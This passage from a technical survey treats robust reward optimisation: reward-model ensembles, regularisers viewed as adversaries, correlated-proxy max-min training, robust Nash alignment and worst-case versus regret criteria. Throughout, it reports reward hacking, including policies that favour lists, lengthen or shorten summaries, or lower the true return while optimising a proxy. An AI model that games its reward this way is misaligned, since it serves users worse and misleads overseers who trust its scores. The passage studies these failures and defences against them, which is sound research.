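They also looked for tricks that every model in an ensemble rewards, and found five. When trained for helpfulness, the policy gave about half its answers as lists, although only 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data were lists. Its summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source when it was trained for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual consistency. These ensembles averaged their models' scores, but taking the minimum would probably not have helped, because the individual models showed the same tendencies.

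The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which doesn't lead all the reward models to the same error. But human raters may slightly but consistently prefer long answers, a preference that every reward model learns and a policy then exaggerates. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles are known to underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data, which is where strong optimisation takes the policy.

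*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) gives theoretical support for the more pessimistic reading. It considers $n$ reward models drawn independently from the same training process. A policy trained on their mean approaches the policy for the process's average reward model, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Adding models therefore brings the policy closer to the one for the true reward if that average equals the true reward, but closer to a biased answer if the average is biased.

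A reward error distorts the policy more when the KL penalty $\lambda$ is small. Compared with training on the true reward, training on a reward with error $N(y)$ multiplies the relative probability of each response $y$ by $e^{N(y)/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, overstating a response's reward by 0.5 makes it about 1.6 times as likely relative to responses with correct scores. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the factor is 148. If all the objectives share the same error, changing their weights doesn't reduce it, but a larger KL penalty limits its effect on the policy.

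### Why disagreement does not reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that detecting an error shared by all the models from their scores requires outside information or further assumptions. If the true quality of a response were lower by some amount, and every model overstated it by that much more, the scores would be exactly the same. Disagreement between the models measures only their separate errors, so it can be low when all of them are wrong and high when their average is quite accurate.

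For models whose errors have equal variance and average correlation $\rho$, they express the strength of an ensemble of $J$ models as an effective number of independent ones,

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more never makes them equivalent to more than two. Afrin and Shihab then bound the loss from searching over responses. Suppose a generator draws $K$ responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the average error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $s^2$, the chosen response falls short of the best one drawn by at most $2s\sqrt{2\ln K}$ on average. For $s = 0.2$, that is 0.94 with 16 responses and 1.72 with 10,000. The bound grows slowly with $K$, and extra models lower it only to the extent that they reduce $s$.

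The same bound holds for any fixed weights, with the variance calculated for those weights. It does not cover weights that depend on the scores, as the game's do.

Detecting an error that all the models in an ensemble share requires a measure of quality from outside the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in this outside measure cannot be distinguished from a shared error, so the designer will overestimate the shared error. Using two outside measures with independent errors solves this, because the noise cancels when the designer compares the model errors calculated from each. They recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge, because two closely related language models are likely to share errors.

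### One component that takes over

Unlike the average, the minimum can be determined entirely by one bad component. With learned rewards, an arbitrary constant can cause this. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so a reward model may add any constant to all its scores for that prompt and fit the data equally well. Suppose one model gives two answers the scores 3 and 1, and another gives them −5 and −4. The second model has the lower score for both answers, so its scores alone determine the result, and the second answer wins. If training had added 9 to both of its scores, they would be 4 and 5. The first model would then have the lower scores, and the first answer would win. Putting each model on a common scale once does not help, because the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues set the constant during training,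 with a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

Noise can also lead the weight player to put weight on the wrong component. Suppose one component has a true average of 1, which the weight player knows exactly, and another has a true average of 1.5 but a standard error of 2 in each batch. A weight player that puts all the weight on the lowest estimate, as in MaxMin-RLHF, picks the second component 40 per cent of the time, although it is not the worst. The multiplicative-weights rule is less affected because it adds up the estimates over many rounds, which averages out the noise. Taking the minimum for each response prevents this averaging. If the same noise affects individual scores, the average of the lower score is 0.43, though neither component averages below 1. The learner can then raise its score by choosing responses on which the noisy model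 is consistent, whether or not they are better.

A component can also take all the weight because no policy does well on it. Suppose the three-policy example had another component, perhaps a requirement that conflicts with the task, on which A and C score −1 and B scores −0.95. This component is always the lowest, so the weight player puts all its weight there and the learner plays only B. Compared with the A–B mixture, the learner gains less than 0.03 on the new component and loses all of the mixture's 0.444 on the first. The learner can still improve its score on this component, unlike on the faulty sensor that reports the same value whatever the policy does, so the training curves look normal.

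Capping the component's weight anywhere below about 0.95 returns the learner to the mixture of A and B, because the small gain on the impossible component no longer makes up for the loss on the others. The guarantee then excludes true rewards that give this component more than the capped weight, which seems a small concession. Measuring every component from the best total that any policy can reach on it would also work here, although the learner would then play A with probability 5/9 instead of 4/9. If the designer did neither from the start, the clearest sign of the problem is a weight that goes to one early in training and stays there while the other components get worse.

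## Letting the adversary choose beyond a list of components

A weight player can only recombine the listed components, so it cannot represent a component that nobody listed or an error that all of them share. An adversary that can choose any reward function can represent both, but it can also make every policy's score arbitrarily low. The designer therefore has to limit it by stating how far the true reward may lie from the training reward. Anyone who trains with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty has already set such a limit, often without knowing it.

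### The adversary inside a regulariser

Write $R(s,a)$ for the training reward. Eysenbach and Levine start from a fact about entropy. The entropy of a policy $\pi$ in a state is the smallest value that $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[-\log q(a\mid s)]$ can take over all policies $q$, and it takes that value at $q=\pi$. Training with an entropy bonus therefore maximises the worst case over all rewards of the form

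$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \log q(a\mid s),$$

where an adversary picks $q$.

Since $-\log q$ is never negative, every reward in this set is at least as high as $R$, which does little to reassure a designer who fears that $R$ is too high. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, avoid this by replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy. The bonus and the penalty differ only by a constant, so they train the same policy, but the constant lowers every reward in the adversary's set. In the earlier example with two actions, the entropy adversary changed rewards of 2 and 1 to 2.31 each. The KL adversary changes them to 1.62 each, lowering one and raising the other.

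The link between regularisers and adversaries is quite general. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that maximising any concave function of the occupancy measure amounts to maximising reward against an adversary who is penalised for changing it. This includes imitation learning, where the objective is closeness to an expert. They also prove that the trained policy is optimal for the adversary's final reward. This result, which they call striking, is weaker than it sounds because every policy is optimal for that reward, under a technical condition that the common regularisers meet. The final reward then has the form $V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ for some function $V$ of the state, and its expected discounted sum along a run reduces to $V$ at the starting state, which is the same for every policy. As with the equilibrium weights, a designer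 who trained a new policy on the adversary's reward could end up with any policy.

### Which errors a KL penalty covers

Let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the amount by which the training reward overstates the true one, so the true reward is $R-\Delta$. For a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the adversary that Brekelmans and colleagues derive may choose any error that satisfies, in every state,

$$\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\, e^{\Delta(s,a)/\beta} \le 1.$$

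To see why, call each term of the sum $q(a\mid s)$. Then $\Delta = \beta\log(q/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and in each state

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta] = \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi}{q}\Big] \le \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The inequality holds because the terms of $q$ sum to at most one, so the last expectation is nonnegative. For every error in the set, the policy's true return is therefore at least its regularised score, which training maximised. The worst error is $\Delta = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which lowers the reward most for the actions whose probability training has raised most.

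These errors are small and awkwardly constrained. Because $e^x \ge 1+x$, the condition forces the average of $\Delta$ under the reference policy to be zero or negative, so the training reward can overstate the reward for some actions only if it understates it for others in the same state. With $\beta=0.1$, if it overstates the reward by 0.05 for actions that make up half of the reference policy's probability, it must understate the reward for the other half by at least 0.105. However much it understates the other half, it can't overstate the first half by more than $\beta\ln 2$, about 0.07.

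Brekelmans and colleagues plot the worst reward errors for an agent that moves on a grid, earning 5 for reaching a pill and losing 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. An error that overstates the reward for every action in a state lies outside the set at any penalty strength. The faulty reward for an intermediate state in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* is an error of this kind.

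Any error $\Delta$ outside the set satisfies the condition once we subtract the constant $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{\Delta/\beta}]$ from it. In a one-step task such as answering a prompt, the true return therefore falls below the regularised score by at most that constant. Suppose the training reward overstates one per cent of the reference model's responses by 1 and is right about the rest. The shortfall is then at most 0.54 at $\beta=0.1$ and at most 0.017 at $\beta=1$.

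A KL penalty does not replace the game over weights. In the three-policy example, with equal weights as the training reward, a reference policy that picks A, B and C equally often, and $\beta=0.1$, the trained policy plays A 58 per cent of the time and has a regularised score of 0.445. If the true weights count only the second component, it earns 0.25. No penalty strength covers this error, because the reference policy earns less under the true weights (0.400) than under equal weights (0.433). The KL term in RMOD's decoding game thus adds some protection of its own, but it could not replace the weight player.

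### Rewards that correlate with a proxy

A limit that compares occupancy measures, instead of action probabilities in each state, can cover errors about states. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed one in 2025. They call the training reward a proxy, and say that it is $r$-correlated with the true reward if the two have correlation $r>0$ over the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits, weighted by the policy's discounted time at each pair. The two rewards may differ by any amount on other pairs. Laidlaw et al. define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy.

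In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng let the adversary pick any reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy. They solve for the worst one with Lagrange multipliers, but splitting each quantity into uncorrelated parts gives the same answer more quickly.

Shift and scale the proxy $P$ so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference policy's visits, and do the same with the true reward $R^*$. Correlation $r$ then means that

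$$R^* = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;U,$$

where $U$ also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $P$. Let $L(s,a)$ be the trained policy's share of time on a pair divided by the reference policy's share. It splits in the same way,

$$L = 1 + gP + hW,$$

where $W$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $P$. The number $g$ is the trained policy's average proxy reward, or its proxy gain over the reference policy. The total shift in visits is the $\chi^2$ divergence, $\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[(L-1)^2]$, so $h = \sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$.

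The trained policy's average true reward is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[L R^*]$. Multiplying out leaves $rg + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;h\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[UW]$. The adversary controls only $U$, and a correlation cannot fall below −1, so the worst case is

$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

The learner maximises this expression. The reference policy scores zero on this scale, so the expression is also the guaranteed improvement over that policy, in standard deviations of the true reward.

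The adversary's set is not convex because it fixes the variance. Allowing smaller variances makes the set convex and leaves the minimum unchanged. The existence proof for the basic game then applies if the reference policy visits every pair.

ORPO (occupancy-regularised policy optimisation), Laidlaw and colleagues' training method, instead subtracts a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy return. This penalises every shift in visits, whereas the max-min objective does not penalise the part of the shift that runs along the proxy itself.

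### When the objective guarantees an improvement

The worst case is positive exactly when

$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{\chi^2}} > \sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

The left-hand side is the correlation, over the reference policy's visits, between the proxy and the visit ratio $L$. With a proxy gain of 1 and a $\chi^2$ of 4, it equals 0.5. At $r=0.9$ the right-hand side is 0.44, and the policy is sure to improve on the reference by at least 0.14 standard deviations. At $r=0.4$ the right-hand side is 0.92, and the policy could be 1.19 standard deviations worse. The worst case breaks even at $r=0.87$, which is a high correlation to require of a proxy.

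Visiting rare pairs more often uses up the allowance quickly. Spending 1 per cent of the time on a pair where the reference policy spends 0.01 per cent adds about 1 to $\chi^2$. A policy that changes its visits in exact proportion to the normalised proxy has a ratio of 1, so any positive $r$ is enough. But this change is not always possible, because visits cannot go below zero and the task's transitions may not allow it.

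The guarantee depends on the correlation, and wrong weights can make it negative. In the three-policy example with a uniform reference policy, the equal-weight proxy has a correlation of 0.92 with the true reward if only the first component matters, and −0.87 if only the second does. Playing A alone shifts visits exactly in proportion to this proxy, so the max-min learner plays A alone for every positive $r$. If only the second component matters, A earns nothing, while the reference policy earns 0.4 and the equilibrium mixture of the weight game earns 4/9. An adversary who may choose any positively correlated reward is therefore not stronger than a weight player in every respect, because although it can represent missing components, it cannot choose weightings that correlate negatively with the proxy.

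### The version with known features

Liu and colleagues worry that the general adversary will choose implausible rewards. Their linear version restricts it to weighted sums of known features with non-negative weights. The adversary is then a weight player again, but the correlation now defines which weights it can choose. An advantage over the basic game is that units no longer matter. Multiplying a feature by ten and dividing its weight by ten gives the same reward, which is allowed in either case because the limit applies to the variance of the whole sum. Zero points don't matter either if the designer first centres each feature on its average under the reference policy. Without centring, it can be impossible to meet the method's requirement that the combined reward average zero, for instance when every feature is a cost.

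The set can be very small. With three centred features, fixing the variance and the correlation leaves the adversary only a curve of weight vectors. The closed-form solution also seems to contain a slip. It decorrelates the features and then requires the transformed weights to be non-negative, which differs from requiring non-negative weights on the original features unless those were already uncorrelated.

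### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues trained on a proxy and scored the result on a separate true reward in five tasks.

- Traffic is the merging task of Pan and colleagues, in which velocity stands in for commute time.
- In the pandemic task, the proxy omits political cost.
- In glucose control, the proxy is the patient's expected cost, while the true reward is the patient's health risk.
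- A gridworld agent waters tomatoes, and the proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- In the language-model task, a reward model with 70 million parameters trains a model with 1.4 billion, and a reward model with eight billion acts as the truth.

They compared their policies with ORPO and with a variant, ORPO*, that estimates the visit ratio more carefully. The ratio comes from a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the two policies' state-action pairs. In the original ORPO code for the traffic task, the discriminator's loss stayed near 1.4, the value it would have if it always gave each policy a probability of one half. Training the discriminator properly increased the running time from 5 hours to 10 in traffic and from 7 hours to 37 in glucose control.

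| True return | Reference | ORPO | ORPO* | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 | −9.9 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | – |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | – |

Both max-min methods beat the reference policy in every task where Liu and colleagues ran them. ORPO has the highest true return in three of the five tasks, but in the pandemic task it falls below the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The comparison also somewhat favours ORPO, because it was tuned using the true reward. In the language-model task, averaging five reward models scored 16.12, less than either max-min method.

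| Estimated worst case | Reference | ORPO | ORPO* | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 | −11,900 |
| Pandemic | 0 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 | −682,000 |
| Glucose | 0 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 | – |
| Tomatoes | 0 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 | – |
| Language model | 0 | −1.84 | – | −0.10 | – |

In four tasks, max-min training has the best worst case of the trained policies, often by a wide margin. But the reference policy scores zero by the formula and every trained policy scores below that, so none of them comes with a guaranteed improvement. In traffic, glucose control and the pandemic task, training started from the reference policy and moved away from a better solution to its own objective. The theorem therefore does not explain the gains in true return.

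Liu and colleagues also computed the worst case over feature weights, once with the proxy's features and once with the true reward's features, some of which were absent from the policies' training.

| Worst case over weights | Traffic, proxy's features | Traffic, true features | Pandemic, proxy's features | Pandemic, true features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| Max-min | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
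| Linear max-min | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

With the proxy's features, only the linear policies have a positive worst case. With the new features, their worst case is no longer positive, while that of the general policies hardly changes. In the pandemic task, it hardly changes because the general policy happens to incur no political cost, so the adversary cannot use the extra feature against it. The linear policy still does much better than the general one there, and only slightly worse in traffic. A decent but incomplete list of features may therefore be more useful than no list.

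### Choosing the correlation

Because $r$ is not known in advance, Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and say that they kept the one whose policy had the best estimated worst case. The values they kept were 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose, and 0.4 for tomatoes and the language model. For tomatoes, though, $r=0.2$ had a better worst case than 0.4 (−0.72 against −1.37). They may have chosen 0.4 because it had the fewest visits to pairs not seen under the reference policy. It also had the highest true return.

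The other values of $r$ did much worse. Across the four tasks with a full set of results, 23 of 36 max-min policies had a lower true return than the reference policy. ORPO did about as badly over a matched range of penalties, though that range was probably too narrow for it. In traffic, even training at $r=0.1$ gave a true return of −1,428, far below the reference policy's −1,004. Small values of $r$ should be safe, because the best policy approaches the reference policy as $r$ approaches zero.

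This looks like a failure of optimisation rather than of the theory. The traffic policy trained at $r=0.3$ has an estimated worst case of −22 when the adversary uses $r=0.9$, whereas the policy trained at $r=0.9$ scores −9,330 on that same objective. The estimates also look unreliable. For a fixed policy, the formula rises at an increasing rate as $r$ grows, but the reported values for the $r=0.3$ policy jump from −2,795 at $r=0.1$ to −268 at $r=0.3$ and then climb slowly. The estimates were still useful for choosing a policy, since the policies trained at the chosen values of $r$ all beat the reference policy.

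A designer could also measure the correlation. Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's state-action pairs and computing a confidence interval. With 100 independent pairs and a sample correlation of 0.6, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. The designer can safely use the lower end for any policy with a positive proxy gain, because the policy's worst case can only improve if the true correlation is higher. Using 0.46 instead of 0.6 raises the ratio the policy has to reach from 0.80 to 0.89.

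### Pairs that the reference policy never visits

A correlation over the reference policy's visits does not limit rewards anywhere else. If the trained policy spends any time on a pair that the reference policy never visits, the adversary can make that pair's reward as low as it likes, and the guarantee disappears. Liu and colleagues therefore leave such pairs out of the worst case and report the time spent on them separately. In the traffic task, ORPO spent about 0.04 per cent of its time on them, and neither max-min method spent any. They detected no such pairs in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but suspect the discriminator may have missed some.

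In the tomato environment, ORPO* has the better worst case on visited pairs, but the max-min policy spends only about a third as much time as ORPO* on unvisited ones. Liu and colleagues count this smaller share of time as greater robustness. By their formula, it gives max-min training the better overall worst case only if an unvisited pair can have a reward more than about 13,000 standard deviations below average.

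The convergence proofs avoid this problem by assuming that every pair receives a minimum share of visits and that the visit ratio is bounded. Under those conditions, the error in the estimated ratio shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The general method then approaches a stationary point, up to errors from the estimated ratio and the batch size. The result for the linear method is weaker and gives no convergence rate.

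### An adversary that changes preferences

With language models, the uncertain object is often a set of comparisons and not a reward. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time, according to estimated probabilities $p^\star_{ij}$ that response $i$ beats response $j$. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, point out that such a policy may rely on responses that win by margins no larger than the noise. They call this "fragile consensus". Their adversary picks the rival $\nu$ and also changes the probabilities:

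$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\nu,\,p}\;\sum_{i,j}\pi_i\nu_j\,p_{ij} - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\nu\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i<j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{ij}\,\|\,p^\star_{ij}) \le \rho.$$

The last sum treats each comparison as a biased coin and adds up the divergences between the changed coins and the estimated ones. Turning a 55 per cent majority into a tie uses 0.005 of the budget $\rho$, and turning an 80 per cent majority into a tie uses 0.22. With 100 comparisons, a 55 per cent majority is one standard error from a tie.

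Suppose there are only two responses, the first beats the second 55 per cent of the time, and the KL penalties are negligible. Ordinary training produces a policy that always gives the first response. A budget of 0.02 lets the adversary move that response's win rate anywhere between about 45 and 65 per cent. The robust policy gives the first response three times in four, which guarantees a win rate of at least 46.25 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for always giving the first response.

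The value of the game is a lower bound on the policy's regularised win rate against every rival and every set of preferences within the budget. Unlike an ensemble, the adversary can represent a mistake that all raters share, but this uses a lot of the budget. If raters slightly favour lists, and five of ten candidate responses are lists, the bias affects 25 comparisons. Shifting each from 50 to 55 per cent uses about 0.125 in total. The same amount could shift a single comparison from 50 to nearly 75 per cent, so a budget large enough for a mild shared bias also makes the policy hedge against large errors in individual comparisons.

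Finding the worst case is hard even for a fixed policy, because the payoff under the rival's best reply is concave in the preferences, and minimising a concave function over a convex set is NP-hard in general. Ahmed and colleagues replace the fixed budget with a penalty $c$ per unit of change. In the resulting four-player game, the policy and the penalty are on one side, and the rival and the preferences are on the other. The value of this game can exceed the original game's by at most a small constant $\delta$, which comes from keeping the probabilities away from 0 and 1, so subtracting $\delta$ from it gives a valid lower bound on the original value.

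The gap between the substitute and the original problem is at most $\rho\,c_{\min}$, where $c_{\min}$ is the smallest allowed value of $c$. The proof that training converges requires $c_{\min}$ to be at least $1/(4\tau)$. With $\tau=0.1$ and $\rho=0.02$, the smallest such $c_{\min}$ gives a bound of 0.05, four times the gain from hedging in the two-response example. The gap vanishes under a further condition. The convergence result applies to the average of the policies produced during training, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds.

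In small games with known preferences, the robust policy had a better worst case on every prompt than NashMD, a standard method without the adversary. On continuations of film reviews, with several groups of annotators, it won under most of the altered preferences. On summaries, outside language models preferred it in five of six configurations, and its performance under the original preferences stayed comparable. If the six configurations were independent, two equally good methods would produce a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 22 per cent of the time. Ahmed and colleagues say the experiments illustrate the method and "verify no guarantee".

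## Deciding between worst-case, average and regret training, and testing the result

In all the games so far, the criterion for choosing a policy is its worst case. A learner that is unsure of its reward can instead maximize expected reward under a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible weight vectors, or it can use minimax regret. A policy's regret under some weights is how much less reward it gets than the best policy for those weights, and the minimax-regret learner picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

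### The criteria on the three-policy example

The payoff is linear in the weights, so a policy's expected payoff under a prior is its payoff at the prior's mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[w\cdot V(\pi)] = \mathbb{E}[w]\cdot V(\pi).$$

A designer who is certain that both components matter equally therefore trains the same policy, A, as one who thinks that only one of them matters but has no idea which. The mean weights are (½, ½) in both cases.

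Regret takes slightly more work. For a fixed policy, it is convex in the weights, because the best attainable payoff is a maximum of linear functions and the policy's own payoff is linear. The largest regret is therefore at a corner of the weight set. In the full set, each corner puts all the weight on one component, so the largest regret is

$$\max_k\,\big[V_k^* - V_k(\pi)\big],$$

where $V_k^*$ is again the highest total that any policy reaches on component $k$. Playing A with probability $p$ and B otherwise gives regrets of $1-p$ and $0.8p$, which are equal at $p = 5/9$. The learner then earns at most 4/9 less than the best policy for the true weights, whatever they are.

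| Criterion | Policy | Value vector | Worst payoff | Payoff at equal weights | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, mean weights (½, ½) | A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| Worst case | A with 4/9, B with 5/9 | (0.444, 0.444) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| Minimax regret | A with 5/9, B with 4/9 | (0.556, 0.356) | 0.356 | 0.456 | 0.444 |

Adding a constant to a component raises $V_k^*$ and $V_k(\pi)$ equally, so regret doesn't change. A designer who uses regret can therefore ignore the zero points that strongly affect the worst-case rule. Scale still matters, but it shifts the policy in the opposite direction from the worst-case rule. Multiplying the second component by ten makes the possible losses on it ten times larger, so the regret learner plays A with probability 1/9 instead of 5/9. The same change raises the worst-case learner's probability of playing A from 4/9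 to 8/9.

Regret training also works when no policy can improve one of the reward components. If a faulty sensor reports −1 whatever the policy does, every policy achieves the best possible total on that component, so its regret is zero. Under worst-case training, the reward-weight player can put all the weight on that component.

A drawback of regret is that it depends on policies the learner never uses. Suppose we add a fourth policy with the value vector (−5, 1). The learner never plays it, but it raises the best attainable total on the second component from 0.8 to 1, which lowers the probability of A from 5/9 to 4/9. The worst-case and expected-reward choices stay the same.

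### How likely is the worst case?

The best-known objection to the worst-case rule comes from the economist John Harsanyi, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He imagines someone choosing between a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and because the plane might crash, the worst-case rule picks New York, however unlikely a crash is. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street. Harsanyi holds that the rule gives reasonable answers only where it roughly agrees with maximising expected utility.

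In the reward game, the probability of a crash corresponds to a weight. Suppose the New York job is worth 0.3 in any case, and the Chicago job is worth 1 without a crash and −1,000 with one. If the adversary may choose any probability, the policy should choose New York. If the designer caps the probability at one in a million, the Chicago job is worth at least 0.998, so the policy should choose Chicago. The objection therefore applies to using the full weight set when the designer knows enough to narrow it, not to the game itself.

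The usual reply is that the prior may be wrong, or that training on it may neglect weights to which it gives low probability. *Which Preferences to Train On?* proves a lemma about such neglect. Suppose one policy earns $\Delta$ more than another under most weights but $\Delta$ less under a difficult group of weights with probability $\varepsilon$. The first policy's average is then higher by $(1-2\varepsilon)\Delta$, although its worst case is lower by $\Delta$. The paper also trained language models on reward weights drawn from three fixed distributions. The distribution concentrated near equal weights did best for the pair harmlessness and helpfulness, and worst for humour and helpfulness. A designer would have had to know this before training to choose the best distribution for each pair.

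In the three-policy example, A earns 0.056 more than the equilibrium mixture if the prior's mean of (½, ½) is right, but 0.444 less if only the second component matters. A designer who trusts the prior with probability $q$, and expects the worst otherwise, should choose A when $0.5q > 4/9$, or $q > 8/9$.

The designer can build this compromise into the game by mixing the prior's mean, with share $q$, and the adversary's choice, with share $1-q$, so that each component has a weight of at least $q/2$. Training with this minimum returns A when $q$ is above 8/9 and the equilibrium mixture when it is below. A partial prior like this seems to describe what many designers know more accurately than either a full prior or none.

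A worst-case rule can also fail to separate good responses from bad ones. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) analyses a rule that scores each response by the lowest reward it receives from any plausible reward function. In one example, the rule provably finds a good response if there are enough candidates, but in another it gives the good candidate and the bad one the same score of zero.

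### When the components are people's interests

In the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, each component is a group of people, so the choice of criterion is also a question of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked which institutions people would agree to if they did not know their own position in society. He argued that they would use the worst-case rule and judge institutions by how the worst-off person fares (the difference principle). Harsanyi had already used the same thought experiment, but gave each person an equal chance of ending up in any position, which makes the society with the highest average utility the rational choice.

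Harsanyi also proved a theorem that *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on training language models for people with different preferences, restates. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences satisfy them too and treat everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Social welfare must then be the sum of individual utilities, apart from a choice of units and zero point.

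Adding the scores of several reward models is not the same as adding the groups' utilities, because under the Bradley-Terry model a group's scores are more spread out if its members choose more consistently, which need not mean that they care more. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) explains that Harsanyi's rule requires utilities measured on a common scale, whereas Rawls's requires only a ranking of who is better or worse off. But the reward game also requires a common scale, because it averages each group's scores over many responses and may mix policies.

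Minimax regret and the worst-case rule lead to different choices in one of Harsanyi's counterexamples. A society has spare resources, which can pay either for advanced mathematics lessons for a gifted person or for training that would slightly help a severely disabled person. Suppose that the lessons would raise the gifted person's welfare from 10 to 15 and the training would raise the disabled person's from 3 to 3.1. The training is chosen under the worst-case rule, and the lessons are chosen if the aim is to maximise the sum. Under minimax regret, the lessons are chosen with probability 0.98, because regret depends only on what each person stands to gain. Adding a constant to one person's welfare therefore doesn't change the result. This is convenient when zero points are arbitrary, but here it leaves out how much worse off the disabled person is to begin with, which is what matters most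 to Rawls.

According to Harsanyi, Rawls accepted such implications because he thought that sacrificing one person's interests for more total satisfaction would treat that person as a mere means. Harsanyi replied that denying people resources they have no prior right to does not use them as a means. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two disagree about moral ideals as well as decision theory, since Rawls's model represents autonomy and reciprocity while Harsanyi's represents impersonality. If so, better estimates of the weights would not settle which rule a developer should use for groups of users.

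### Asking about the rewards that matter

When the designer can answer questions, regret helps to choose which ones to ask. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) starts with an upper and a lower bound on the reward for every state-action pair. An adversary picks a reward function within the bounds and a rival policy, and the learner minimises the margin by which the rival policy outperforms its own. If the learner can keep this margin to at most $\delta$, no policy beats the learner's by more than $\delta$ under any reward function within the bounds.

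Two alternating programs compute the policy. The first, a linear program, finds the best reply to a short list of adversarial choices. The second finds the choice that hurts this reply most and adds it to the list. They stop when no choice is worse than those already listed. The second program takes a lot of computation because it contains a yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) cites a proof by Xu and Mannor that the general problem is NP-hard. A game over a handful of weights is easier, because one training run for each corner of the weight set gives all the best attainable payoffs. If the designer allows all weights, that is one run per reward component.

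Each question has the form "is the reward for this action in this state at least $b$?", where $b$ is halfway between the current bounds on that reward. Of the rules Regan and Boutilier tried for choosing which state-action pair to ask about, the best was to multiply the gap between each pair's bounds by how often the learner or the rival visits the pair, and choose the pair with the highest result.

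On 20 random tasks with ten states and five actions, this method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. At the end, the bounds still had 68 per cent of their original total width. In a larger task, dividing computing resources between two servers, its questions covered 12 per cent of the 900 state-action pairs, compared with 68 per cent when a worst-case policy guided the questions. Except at the very start, the regret-guided questions also led to better worst-case payoffs. These results depend on simulated users who answer every question correctly, whereas real designers will make mistakes.

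In a small problem, asking the designer one question can greatly reduce the largest regret. Suppose we ask in the three-policy example whether the first weight is at least ½. If it is, A is optimal and the largest regret falls from 0.444 to zero. If not, the learner plays A with probability 1/9 and the largest regret falls to 0.089.

Such answers may not be enough for the next system. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a regret bound for one set of possible outcomes does not generally transfer to another. If engineers improve B from (0, 0.8) to (0, 2) after the designer has answered yes, A's largest regret rises from zero to 0.5. A precise estimate of the weights would still be useful after the change.

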